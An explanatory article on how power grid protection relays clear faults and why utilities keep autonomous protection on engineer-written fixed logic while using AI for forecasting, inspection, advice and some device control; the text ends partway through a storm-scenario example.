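# Why electric grid protection stays outside AI control while AI takes on other grid work

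## What does a grid protection system do, and who controls it?

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to customers through high-voltage transmission lines, substations and lower-voltage distribution lines. Equipment failure, lightning, wind or a falling tree can create an abnormal path for current, called a fault. The current in a fault can be many times the normal load. It can wreck equipment and start fires, and if it lasts too long, nearby generators can lose synchronism, meaning that they no longer turn in step with the rest of the grid. Protection systems detect the fault and disconnect the faulty equipment before that happens, usually in about a tenth of a second.

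Utilities now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of their grid work, including forecasting, planning, inspection and advising control room staff. Protection still runs almost entirely on fixed logic, meaning rules written by engineers that always give the same output for the same input and settings. It disconnects a faulty line without prior human approval, so people control protection through the work they do before and after a fault.

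The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the continent's mandatory grid standards. Its *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) lists the parts of a protection system. The central part is the protective relay, which measures current and voltage. When it detects a fault, it signals a switch called a circuit breaker to open and interrupt the current. Engineers use the word "trip" for both the relay's signal and the breaker's opening. The supporting parts are sensors that scale thousands of amperes down to a level the relay can measure, communication links between substations, control wiring, and a battery supply that keeps working when the grid voltage collapses.

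### One short circuit, from start to finish

Suppose lightning strikes a 230-kilovolt line and an arc forms from one of its three conductors, or phases, across the insulator to the steel tower. *Transmission Line Setting Calculations* (Thompson and Heidfeld, 2014), a guide for protection engineers, puts this kind of fault, from one phase to ground, at 70 percent of all faults on high-voltage transmission systems. Faults across all three phases, which threaten stability most, make up 5 percent.

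Within a few thousandths of a second of a fault on a power line, the current jumps and the voltage sags. A relay at each end of the line continuously samples both. Most relays filter the samples to extract the component at the grid's own frequency, which takes about one cycle of the alternating current (17 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid, 20 on a 50-hertz one). Some newer relays work from the first instants of the disturbance and respond in a few milliseconds. The relay compares the result with thresholds and time delays that engineers have entered, and if the values meet the condition for a fault on this line, it energises the breaker's trip coil. On many lines the two relays also exchange a signal to establish that the fault lies between them. ENTSO-E's *Best Protection Practices for HV and EHV AC-Transmission Systems* (2018), a guide from the association of European transmission operators,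 allows about 20 milliseconds for that signal.

Then the breaker opens. Its contacts part, an arc forms between them, and the breaker extinguishes the arc as the alternating current passes through zero. A modern "two-cycle" breaker needs 33 to 40 milliseconds for this. Together, the steps take roughly 50 to 80 milliseconds, which fits ENTSO-E's statement that modern relays and breakers can generally clear a fault in less than 100. The limit is the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before generators lose synchronism. ENTSO-E puts it at usually less than 150 milliseconds on the highest-voltage networks, which is shorter than the 200 or so that a person needs just to press a button when a light comes on. Reno and Blakely's *AI-Based Protective Relays for Electric Grid Resiliency* gives a looser figure of under 250 milliseconds for grid protection in general.

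Sometimes the breaker sticks. If current still flows after the trip order, a breaker-failure function trips the breakers on all sides of the stuck one. ENTSO-E wants this done within 300 milliseconds at 250 kilovolts and above, and within 500 milliseconds at lower voltages.

Restoration also usually begins without human help. Most lightning faults leave no lasting damage once the arc is out, so the protection scheme recloses the breaker after a short pause. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a committee of power engineers, describes the common arrangement for a fault on one phase. The relays open only that phase, at both ends of the line, and typically reclose it in under a second. The pause is needed because the two healthy phases can feed a weaker "secondary" arc through the air by capacitive coupling.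 If the breaker closes while this arc still burns, the fault returns and the relay trips the line without reclosing it again. In one recorded case, the scheme waited 1.2 seconds, although the arc had gone out early enough to allow reclosing after 0.5 seconds.

Automatic reclosing is normally off for faults in cables, transformers and generators, because the damage is likely to be permanent. In those cases, and whenever reclosing fails, the equipment stays out of service until a system operator, the certified person who directs the grid in real time, finds out what happened and arranges for a crew to inspect or repair it. That can take minutes or days.

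### Two ways to fail

A relay misoperates if it does nothing when there is a fault or trips when there is none. Dependability is how reliably protection trips when it should, and security (which here does not mean cybersecurity) is how reliably it avoids tripping when it should not. NERC also treats a trip that comes too late as a failure of dependability and one that comes faster than designed as a failure of security.

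Thompson and Heidfeld describe two "knobs" the engineer can turn, sensitivity and delay. A more sensitive relay catches weaker faults but is more likely to trip on heavy load or on a fault in the next line. A longer delay gives a disturbance time to pass or another relay time to act, but it also lets a real fault burn longer. Most settings therefore have two limits, one for dependability and one for security, and the engineer looks for a value between them with some margin on each side.

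Their worked example concerns a fault detector, an element that must register enough current before the main relay may trip. The weakest fault it must catch draws 2,400 amperes, so with a 50 percent margin the threshold must not exceed 1,200. The line's emergency load rating is 700 amperes, so the threshold should be at least 770 to keep load current from activating the detector. Any setting from 770 to 1,200 satisfies both limits, and for this kind of element they choose 770. If the weakest fault drew only 1,200 amperes, the dependability limit would drop to 600, below the load rating, and no setting would satisfy both limits. By their rule, the engineer would then give up security.

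Adding a second relay can reduce either missed faults or wrong trips, but it increases the other. Suppose each of two independent relays misses one fault in 100 and trips wrongly on one harmless event in 100. If either relay can trip the breaker alone, a fault goes uncleared only when both fail, which happens once in 10,000, but wrong trips nearly double to about two in 100. If the breaker opens only when both relays agree, wrong trips fall to one in 10,000 and missed faults rise to about two in 100. ENTSO-E recommends the first arrangement for the highest-voltage lines, with two main protections that act independently. For busbars, the heavy conductors in a substation to which many lines connect, it describes a "two out of two" scheme in which two separate criteria must hold, because a wrong trip there would disconnect everything at once.

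Line protection has traditionally leaned towards dependability because, according to Thompson and Heidfeld, a power system usually tolerates losing an extra line better than an uncleared fault. This is partly why false trips far outnumber failures to trip.

The trade-off doesn't always hold, because a better measurement can improve both qualities. *Transmission Line Setting Calculations* (Thompson, Heidfeld and Oakes, 2021) gives the example of line differential protection. Relays at the two ends of a line compare the current entering it with the current leaving it, and a difference means that current is escaping in between. These relays are sensitive and unlikely to trip for a fault elsewhere, but they depend on a working communication link.

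### A rule based on current

The simplest relays measure only current. An inverse-time overcurrent relay trips faster the larger the current is, and a widely used version, the "standard inverse" curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has this formula:

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the time to trip in seconds, I is the measured current, and Is is the current above which the relay starts timing. TMS, the time multiplier setting, stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The engineer chooses Is and TMS, and the formula's other constants are fixed.

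With a time multiplier setting (TMS) of 0.1 and a current ten times the relay's current setting, the trip time is 0.1 × 0.14 / (10^0.02 − 1), or about 0.30 seconds. The relay takes 0.43 seconds at five times the current setting and about one second at twice the setting. At exactly the current setting, the denominator is zero and the relay never trips.

Engineers use the multiplier to set the order in which relays trip. A second relay closer to the power source, carrying the same current and with the same Is but TMS = 0.2, would trip after 0.59 seconds for the same fault. The 0.3-second difference gives the relay nearer the fault time to trip its own breaker, so that only the customers beyond it lose power. If that relay or breaker fails, the second relay clears the fault, but more customers lose power. ENTSO-E advises a margin of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds between successive digital relays.

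Thompson and Heidfeld advise against relying on overcurrent relays for faults between phases on transmission lines, because the size of a fault current depends on which power plants and lines are in service. That changes from season to season and even hour to hour.

### A rule based on distance, and the backup zones

A distance relay reduces this dependence by also using voltage. Voltage divided by current gives impedance, and a line's impedance grows with its length, so the impedance measured at the relay indicates how far away the fault is.

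For example, a 100-kilometre line with an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre has a total impedance of 30 ohms. In normal service, the line operates at 230 kilovolts, which is 133 kilovolts from one phase to ground, and carries 600 amperes. The relay divides 133 kilovolts by 600 amperes and gets about 221 ohms. If a fault drops the voltage at the relay to 60 kilovolts and raises the current to 4,000 amperes, the relay measures 15 ohms, which puts the fault 50 kilometres away, at the middle of the line. If the engineer has set the reach at 80 percent of the line, or 24 ohms, the relay trips with no intentional delay because 15 ohms is within that reach.

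The relay's reach is set to only 80 percent of the line because the sensors and the engineer's model of the line both have errors. With a reach of 100 percent, the relay could not reliably distinguish a fault just before the far substation from one just beyond it, on someone else's line. Thompson and Heidfeld put the usual reach of this instantaneous zone, called Zone 1, at 80 to 90 percent and insist that it must never extend past the end of the line.

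Zone 2 covers the rest of the line. It commonly reaches 120 to 150 percent of the line, so it is sure to include the far end, but it also includes part of whatever lies beyond. Engineers therefore delay it by 18 to 24 cycles, or 0.3 to 0.4 seconds at 60 hertz, so that the relays at the next substation can clear their own faults first. A fault 90 kilometres down the example line measures 27 ohms, which is outside Zone 1 but inside Zone 2, so without a communication link the relay trips only after the delay.

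Zone 3 reaches 200 percent or more and has an even longer delay. It provides remote backup if the relay or breaker at the neighbouring substation fails. NERC's *Transmission System Phase Backup Protection* (2011) compares it with local backup, a second set of equipment in the same substation. Remote backup shares no components with the equipment that failed, so a single dead battery cannot disable both. But it is slower and generally has to disconnect more of the grid to isolate the same fault.

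Zone 3 is also the zone most likely to trip wrongly under heavy load. When a grid is under stress, current rises and voltage falls, so V/I falls. After Zone 3 and similar relays helped to spread the 2003 blackout in North America, NERC wrote a rule on how much load a line must be able to carry without its relays tripping. Thompson and Heidfeld give the test point as 150 percent of the line's four-hour emergency rating at 85 percent of normal voltage. For the example line, with an assumed emergency rating of 1,000 amperes, that is about 75 ohms, far below the everyday 221 and not far above a Zone 3 reach of 60. (The relay also uses the angle between voltage and current, which gives the engineer some more room in choosing the settings.) *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), the order in which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the rule, gives the rule's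 purpose as detecting all faults reliably without limiting the line's load or interfering with the operators' work.

The percentages are starting points, and real lines often need different ones. Thompson and Heidfeld describe a 42-mile line with a 7-mile branch that leaves it at mile 26. A fault at the end of the branch is 33 miles from the relay, well within a Zone 2 of 125 percent, or about 52 miles. But the relay's end of the line supplies only 29 percent of the current in the branch. The rest comes from elsewhere and adds to the voltage drop along the branch without passing through the relay. If the branch has the same impedance per mile as the main line, the relay measures its 7 miles as 24, and the fault appears to be 50 miles away, only just inside the zone. With one other piece of the grid out of service, the share drops to 13 percent and the apparent distance rises to about 80 miles,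 where only Zone 3 will respond. The relay can't correct for this from its own measurements, so an engineer has to calculate the effect beforehand and enter a different setting.

### Which parts of the grid act alone

Relays are the fastest of several layers that keep a grid running. NERC distinguishes protection, which disconnects equipment to isolate a fault or prevent damage, from control, which keeps voltages and loadings within limits or reconfigures the grid to keep it intact. The layers above the relays are mostly control. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2025) similarly separates faults from disturbances, such as a drift in frequency, that do not necessarily require immediate disconnection.

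Remedial action schemes take planned steps, such as shutting down a generator or cutting off some customers, when a defined event threatens the wider grid. Underfrequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency falls below set values, a sign that generation is well short of demand. In automatic generation control, a central computer makes small adjustments to the output of power plants to keep the frequency steady and the flows between regions as planned.

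| Layer | Typical time scale | Does it act alone? | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Under 0.1 s for main protection, about 0.3 s to a few seconds for backup | Yes | Type of relay, settings, backup arrangement |
| Remedial action schemes | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Yes, once armed | Which events count and which steps follow |
| Underfrequency load shedding | A fraction of a second to several seconds after the frequency crosses a threshold | Yes | Thresholds, and whose supply goes first |
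| Automatic generation control | A new signal every few seconds, with effect over minutes | Yes, within limits | Limits, participating plants, when to suspend it |
| System operators | Minutes to hours | No, people act | Redispatch, switching, manual load shedding, restoration |
| Planners and protection engineers | Days to years | No, people act | New lines and plants, studies, settings |

Whether a relay or a human operator handles a problem depends more on the time available than on the importance of the decision. An overhead line carrying too much current heats up and sags over minutes, so according to ENTSO-E, the dispatcher normally handles the overload, not a relay. The dispatcher can shift generation elsewhere and keep the line in service. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) lists this kind of work, balancing supply with demand and keeping equipment within its limits, among the fundamentals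 of reliability, along with adequate operator training. A short circuit leaves no time for an operator to respond, so a relay handles it.

The grid's four fastest layers act without waiting for human approval, and have done so for decades. Relays and underfrequency load shedding are low-level automation, meaning fixed logic that acts on local measurements. Anyone who objects to AI in protection because machines should not act alone has to explain why the objection does not apply to existing relays.

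### How people control logic that acts without them

Human control of protection means that people choose and test the logic and are accountable for it. Most of the work goes into settings. For a study of a wide area, ENTSO-E recommends simulating thousands of faults on a computer model of the grid to check whether the right relays trip in the right order. The simulations should cover peak load with all plants running and off-peak load with some plants and lines out. A new line or power plant, the closure of an old plant, or a misoperation is a reason to repeat the study.

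Much of this is compulsory in North America. Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024), a presentation from the body that enforces NERC's rules in Texas, lists the steps of a coordination study: define the boundary of the network, choose scenarios, check the models, pair each primary relay with its backup, run the study, document the results, and settle conflicts with neighbouring companies. In the last step, companies may agree, based on engineering judgement, to leave some of the issues as they are.

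Thompson and Heidfeld note that a setting calculation may stay in use for more than 20 years, and they want the engineer to write down the reasons along with the numbers. They also prefer a method in which the engineer calculates an upper and a lower limit and picks a value between them, because people are more likely to apply a formula blindly if it gives a single number.

The next step is testing, because a relay may go years without a fault to respond to, and a broken component can go unnoticed in that time. NERC therefore emphasizes routine maintenance and continuous monitoring of the relay's own condition. After a trip, engineers review the records to determine whether the relay should have operated. *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, NERC standard PRC-004-6, requires a company whose backup relay cleared a fault on another company's equipment to notify the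 owner of the protection it backed up. Someone then has to find the cause and, if it is a bad setting, correct it.

This is real control, but it is slow, and it is only as good as the engineers' understanding of the grid. If their study omits a scenario, nobody can catch the mistake in the 100 milliseconds the protection system has to respond.

### Fixed logic, learned models, language models and agents

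The term "AI" is used loosely in this field. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine government agencies from seven countries, counts some rule-based industrial control as "non-machine-learning-based" AI. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. By that classification, parts of the grid have run on AI for a long time, and the dispute over protection would make little sense. The important distinction for protection is between rules that engineers write and behaviour that comes from training on data.

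Conventional relays and learned models differ less than they seem to. PSRC points out that almost every relay is already a classifier, which uses features such as current or impedance to decide between "fault" and "no fault". An engineer draws the boundary in a conventional relay using physics and experience, while an algorithm draws it from examples in a learned model, where the boundary can be far more complex. *A review of machine learning applications in power system protection* (Porawagamage, Dharmapala and colleagues, 2024) describes learned models that replace a relay's logic and others that assist it or run in parallel. If engineers freeze a learned model after training and build no randomness into it, it gives the same output for the same input, like a conventional relay, but they lose a rule that they can read and trace back to the physics.

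At least one commercial protection product already uses a learned model, in a modest role. PSRC describes a small neural network, trained on simulated and real fault records, that detects whether the secondary arc has gone out before a line recloses. The product weighs the network's result together with those from conventional criteria based on harmonics and voltage angles.

Large language models are learned models that produce text. CISA notes that their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question does not always get the same answer. An AI agent is software that can act on its output, for instance by issuing a command to another system, and many agents now run on language models. According to CISA, the levels that run physical equipment, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, typically use predictive models, while language models typically stay in the business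 networks above and work at most on data that the company has exported from those levels.

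## What do utilities let AI do, and where do they stop it?

Most AI on the grid today produces information for a person to act on, such as a forecast, a list of worn transformers or a suggested repair plan. But AI already adjusts customers' batteries and thermostats without human approval, and some small industrial controllers run learned models. Utilities leave the decision to trip a transmission line almost entirely to fixed logic. The importance of a task partly explains where they allow AI, but it matters more whether a person or another system can catch a mistake before it reaches the equipment.

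### Forecasts and market data

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand for about 90 percent of the state's load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that its staff already use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, in total and for each battery. The other predicts the demand of large consumers that can cut their use at short notice, such as cryptocurrency mines. Both tools update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

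Battery charge is worth forecasting because a battery, unlike a gas plant, can run out within an hour or two. A 100-megawatt battery that stores 200 megawatt-hours can run at full output for 96 minutes when 80 percent full, but only 48 minutes when 40 percent full. Staff who expect 96 minutes on a hot evening but have only 48 may schedule too little other generation.

The main forecast is the average of seven learned models, most of them built from decision trees, which produce a number from a series of if-then questions. A neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT staff view the results on an internal web page and use them to investigate problems in the market, so a bad forecast can mislead staff but cannot directly change a generator's output.

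A tool for finding false prices at ERCOT was still in development in August 2025. ERCOT's dispatch program regularly picks the cheapest mix of plants that the lines can carry, which sets the price of power. If the input data are wrong, so is the price. The team that checks prices uses fixed rules, and ERCOT admits that this is slow and error-prone, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new tool combines statistical tests with learned models, and in early results it found the cause of price anomalies faster. Fixed logic is therefore not always the better choice. It performs poorly here, and trying something else poses little danger because staff review each suspicious price before acting on it.

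ERCOT's list of possible future uses is longer and includes models that estimate how far a forecast may be off in a given kind of weather, trace a power oscillation to its source, or speed up the calculations that operators use to study what would happen if a line failed. All of these would still only provide information to staff. ERCOT blames slow adoption on scattered and incomplete data, on models that are hard to explain, and on a workforce that knows power systems better than machine learning. It also notes that data nobody considered sensitive may need stronger security and backup once operators base critical decisions on them, so a forecast becomes more expensive to run the closer it comes to being used for control.

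PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, reached a similar view a year earlier. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it reports on its own experiments and calls AI's potential enormous. But it does not expect to realise that potential overnight, and it names five needs that a utility must meet first.

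### Interconnection studies and the Genesis Mission

Before a power plant or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate the grid with the new connection included. They check whether any line would overload or any voltage would leave its limits, in normal service and after the loss of another line. AI can set up the models and screen many more combinations than an engineer could, but an engineer still approves or rejects the connection. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working together on machine learning for this purpose. ERCOT has also considered a model that predicts which proposed plants will get built, which would help its planners judge future reserves.

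In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, an Idaho National Laboratory guide for utilities choosing AI projects, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) rate interconnection studies as a high-consequence use of AI, even though the studies take place far from the control room. A flawed study can let a plant connect where it will overload equipment, and the error may stay hidden until the plant starts up. The workbook also classes the technology as ready for use and widely deployed. Utilities presumably accept AI in this work despite the high stakes because engineers have plenty of time to check it.

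Much of the recent American news about AI and the grid concerns the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that funds AI for scientific research. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that some of the money goes to tools meant to help run the grid, shorten the studies for new connections and assist control room staff in real time. Arizona State University will lead one project to develop an AI tool for scenario planning, which should help planners prepare for unstable supply and decide sooner what to build, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects in all fields. Because these are research awards, they show what the government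 wants AI to do on the grid but are not evidence that a utility has let it do so.

### Inspection, maintenance and outage prediction

The industry seems most comfortable using AI for inspection. Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, told Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI five years ago now use it, along with drones, in new projects. A model analyzes photographs or sensor data from a transformer or breaker and produces a health score or an alert. An engineer reviews the result and decides whether to send a crew.

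Jones and colleagues put this kind of monitoring in their lowest tier of consequence, along with models that predict when a machine will fail. Maintenance planning takes weeks or months, and the traditional inspections continue whatever the model predicts, so a flaw the model misses will probably be found some other way. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit.

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology that includes a fictional case of this sort. A company wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails, and hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The model can read the generator's data but cannot write anything back. Software logs every input and output, and a statistical check flags predictions that look unusual. The main risk the agencies name is that the company will replace parts too early.

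Outage prediction works in a similar way, but more is at stake. A model combines data on past outages, weather, vegetation and equipment condition to estimate where the next failures are likely, and planners use the estimate to decide where to trim trees or reinforce a line. Jones and colleagues rate this use as moderate in consequence and ready for use. They rate software that manages an outage in progress as high in consequence and still emerging. It suggests where to send crews and in what order to operate switches, and a mistake could delay restoring power to a hospital or endanger a line worker.

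Wildfire detection also gets a high rating, even though a person makes the final decision. AI scans video from camera networks for smoke, and other models predict where power lines might start a fire. The utility may then switch off a line as a precaution. A missed fire can destroy a town, and a false alarm can cut power to people who depend on medical equipment at home. Utilities still use these systems, and Jones and colleagues describe that use as widespread. People are poor at watching hundreds of camera feeds, and an alert leaves at least a little time for someone to check the image.

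Claims that a utility "uses AI" need care, because pilots are common but few produce lasting results. Jones and colleagues cite a cross-industry finding that only 5 percent of AI pilots deliver lasting value. Their running example is an unnamed large utility whose executives ordered staff to use AI for planning power plant outages. Managers, engineers and finance staff each interpreted the order differently. The team eventually split it into four tasks, including sequencing work and guiding junior planners, and won approval for a phased pilot.

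### Advice in the control room

AI that advises system operators is at an earlier stage. TenneT, which runs the transmission grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. It gives operators context and recommendations, and the advice goes only from the tool to the operator. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) are developing a virtual assistant for operators. NREL's *Control Room of the Future* describes the simulator behind it, which imitates operations on the whole western North American grid, including extreme events. That makes it a good place to test an assistant, though such tests don't involve a live grid.

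ERCOT sees possible uses for language models. They could search its manuals, summarise measurements from across the grid and recommend steps in an emergency, including load shedding. But ERCOT warns that the models have had little training on power systems, lack safety guardrails and do not adapt to physical principles, which makes them less reliable in critical applications. It wants experts to oversee them and operators to make the final decisions. Safety would then depend partly on whether a tired operator would catch a plausible but wrong recommendation.

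Jones and colleagues are even more cautious. Their catalogue groups language models that recommend actions during complex events with fully autonomous control, in a single entry at the highest consequence tier. This seems too strict for a tool that can only display text, and inconsistent with how they treat other advisory AI. But it reflects a legitimate worry that advice given during an emergency leaves little time for a second opinion.

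### Where AI already acts by itself

If utilities simply banned AI from acting, the line would be easy to describe. They don't. Some demand response programmes use AI to learn customers' habits and control smart devices, for example by turning down air conditioning at peak times. Other platforms coordinate thousands of rooftop solar systems, batteries and car chargers, and dispatch them automatically when part of the local grid nears its limits. Jones and colleagues class both as ready for use, which in their terms means that many utilities have deployed them. Nobody approves each change to each thermostat, and nobody could. (The catalogue does not separate learned models from conventional optimisation, so it's hard to know how much of this is AI in the narrower sense.)

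Device control in homes gets a moderate risk rating because a mistake mostly means an uncomfortable customer or a smaller reduction in peak demand, and staff supervise the programme as a whole. Dispatch of many distributed resources gets a high rating. If a model makes thousands of batteries charge at once when they should discharge, or the reverse, the error can disrupt voltages and spread across several distribution lines.

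AI has also reached the local controllers that run physical equipment. CISA sorts uses of AI by a widely used model of industrial networks, with field equipment at the bottom and office systems at the top:

| Level | What is there | AI that the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | None running here; the devices supply data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or maintain a safe state |
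| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including stored data | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend steps to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of operational data |

A protective relay belongs at level 1, where the agencies already find learned models in some modern controllers. So a rule that kept AI out of the lower levels would not match current practice. A model's task matters more than its level, because warning that a motor sounds odd is very different from deciding to disconnect a line.

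A utility may also end up with AI it never chose. CISA notes that vendors increasingly build models into their devices, for instance to predict changes in grid frequency, and that some of these features may need an internet connection. It expects that future devices will be able to help engineer and modify controls. The agencies advise buyers to have the contract state what AI a product contains, whether it can work without the vendor's cloud, and when the operator can switch the AI off. This is sensible advice, because a utility cannot enforce its own limits on AI if it does not know what AI its devices contain.

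### How much harm an error can do

Consequence is the most obvious criterion, and Idaho National Laboratory's Cognito method gives utilities a procedure for applying it. A utility first looks up its project in a catalogue of 25 uses, of which eight are rated low in consequence, nine moderate, six high and two highest. Both uses in the highest tier involve autonomous control, including AI that changes protection settings or acts on faults by itself. Jones and colleagues label them "future state", meaning they are still being researched, have no significant deployment and are typically at least three to five years from wide use.

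Next the utility scores what would happen if the AI failed, gave wrong output or performed badly. It assigns 0 to 5 points in each of nine categories: loss of service, length of outage, safety, equipment damage, privacy, loss of data, cost, reliability statistics and reputation. A total of up to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high. For medium and high risks, the utility must write down where the AI's authority ends, how it could fail and how staff would notice.

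Adding up the points can understate severe risks. A failure that blacked out a large area for days and killed someone would score five in three categories, and if it scored nothing elsewhere, the total of 15 would count as low risk. In practice it would also score on cost and reputation. But a relay holds no customer records and its failure destroys no important data, so two of the nine categories would normally stay at zero. A protection function would then need 31 of the remaining 35 points to count as high risk. The catalogue is the better guide here because it puts autonomous protection directly in the top tier.

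The catalogue also shows that the consequence of using AI depends on the setting. Jones and colleagues rate its use to arrange switching sequences for planned maintenance as low-consequence, because staff have ample time to review the plan. They rate its use to calculate sequences during an outage as high-consequence, even though the output could be the same list of switches.

One weakness of the method is that several of the low and moderate ratings assume a person will check the output. If staff stopped checking carefully, errors would have worse consequences even though the software hadn't changed. A utility that relies on such a rating should therefore confirm periodically that staff still review the output.

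### How much time there is, and whether the action can be undone

The time available determines what kind of check is possible. Staff have several chances to notice a problem with tomorrow's demand forecast, and they can compare it with actual demand as the day goes on. A dispatcher has minutes to review a suggested route for a repair crew, but nobody can review a relay's decision before it takes effect.

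One of the main reasons Jones and colleagues put autonomous protection in the highest tier is that people have no chance to validate an action before the system carries it out. This is also true of existing relays, so it is not an argument against AI in particular. However, engineers find it harder to establish beforehand how a learned model will behave than how a relay will, because of difficulties with testing rather than the speed at which the model acts.

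Reversibility matters because it limits the harm done while learning from mistakes. An energy trader can correct a bad bid in the next trading interval, and a customer can turn the thermostat back up. But if someone energises a line while a crew is working on it, switching it off again does not undo the injury. Jones and colleagues do not score reversibility separately, but two of their scales reflect it. The outage scale ranges from momentary to several days, and the equipment damage scale ranges from quick restoration to complete replacement.

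An action can also be easy to reverse in one place but have effects across the grid that can't be undone. A breaker that has opened can close again within a second, but by then other lines have picked up the current, and some may have tripped too.

### What the software can reach

The most reliable way to stop AI from operating equipment is to deny it write access, the ability to change a setting or send a command. An account that can only read data cannot open a breaker, no matter how wrong the model is. Write access is therefore a clearer boundary than any policy about how staff should treat AI advice.

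Network design can enforce that boundary. CISA recommends that systems in the control network push data out to the AI, so that the AI never needs a standing connection into that network. In one possible setup for a maintenance model, substation sensors send their readings to the control system, which stores them in a database. A one-way link copies selected readings to a holding area outside the control network, where the company can inspect and log what passes through. The model runs on the business network, with no cable or software connection that carries commands back to the substation. It reads the copies and produces a recommendation. An engineer reads the recommendation and, if she agrees, enters a work order or asks an operator to act.

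This layout protects against attackers as well as errors. Someone who takes over the AI can corrupt its advice but can't use it to reach the equipment directly. The protection isn't complete, because a person may believe the corrupted advice and act on it. The outgoing data are also a risk, because network diagrams and equipment settings stay useful to an attacker for years. CISA warns that even short-lived measurements can remain in a model trained on them.

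This arrangement does not work for relays. A relay has to measure, decide and trip within a few hundredths of a second, and the trip is a command to equipment. An AI making that decision would need write access and would have to run in the substation. The arrangement that makes AI acceptable in maintenance therefore keeps it out of protection, however good the model is.

### Who approves, and what happens when the AI fails

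Where AI can affect equipment, the agencies want people involved. CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of operational technology when no person can step in before an action takes effect. If AI only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the company's existing procedure for approving changes. If AI updates control logic, it calls for points at which a person must intervene, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or an independent sensor gives a conflicting reading. CISA's reason is that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them.

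The second safeguard is the ability to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual operation. The company should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must get before it switches. Returning to manual operation only works if staff can still run the equipment by hand, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to do so. Manual operation isn't an option for a relay, so the fallback would have to be another relay with fixed logic.

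The agencies give their strongest warning about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can invent plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. By safety the agencies mean preventing physical harm to people and property, which would surely include disconnecting a live wire that has fallen on a road. The warning does not settle whether the small predictive models that the same document describes in local controllers can make such decisions. For those, the agencies advise testing them first on separate equipment, keeping them within safe limits and watching for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data.

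The guidance is voluntary and, by its own terms, imposes no requirements and overrides no existing ones. It is still the clearest official account of where utilities should limit AI's role in the grid.

NERC distinguishes three modes of operation for AI, based on how much authority it has: decision support, co-pilot and active control. In decision support, AI supplies information and the operator works out what to do. A co-pilot can propose or prepare the operator's next step. In active control, AI changes something on the grid itself. Cognito's tiers instead rank uses by potential harm, and more authority does not always mean more harm. For example, control of home thermostats is active control but has moderate consequences, whereas a wildfire camera has high consequences even though it only provides decision support.

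A utility needs to consider both authority and consequence. If it looked only at authority, it would worry about thermostats but approve a smoke detector that nobody had tested properly. Considering only consequence might lead it to keep AI out of interconnection studies, even though engineers have months to find a mistake in them. Active control of protection is the case that ranks high on both scales.

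Utilities could also give AI active control in steps. AI might at first act only after a person approves each change. It might then act unless someone objects within a set time, later act freely within limits that engineers have fixed, and finally set those limits itself. Each step removes a check. CISA's advice on testing suggests that a company could justify a step by testing the AI first in simple simulations, then on realistic equipment that is not connected to the live process, and only then in production. An AI-controlled relay could go through all of those tests, but it acts too quickly for a person to approve or object to each action.

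### One storm, four tasks

Suppose a storm is heading for a district with overhead lines. The utility has four decisions to make that AI might help with, and applying the criteria leads to a different answer for each.

| Task | Harm if wrong | Time to catch an error | Can it be undone? | Access AI needs | Sensible role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm forecast | Idle crews or slower repairs | Hours | Yes, with the next forecast | Read only | Produce the forecast |
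| Switching order | Injury, damage, longer outage | Minutes | On paper yes, afterwards not always | Read only | Draft it for an operator |
| Voltage adjustment | Poor voltage, worn equipment | Seconds to minutes | Usually | Write, within limits | Act inside fixed limits |
| Relay trip | Equipment damage, fire, wider outage | None | Only in part | Write, directly to the breaker | None without fixed logic beside it |

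A day ahead, a model predicts strong gusts for the next evening and estimates how many lines will fail. A manager then decides how many crews to call in. If the model is wrong, the utility pays for overtime it didn't need, or customers wait longer for repairs. The manager can compare the prediction with the national weather service's and change the plan as new forecasts arrive. The model needs only weather data and copies of old outage records, so it can run entirely on the business network.

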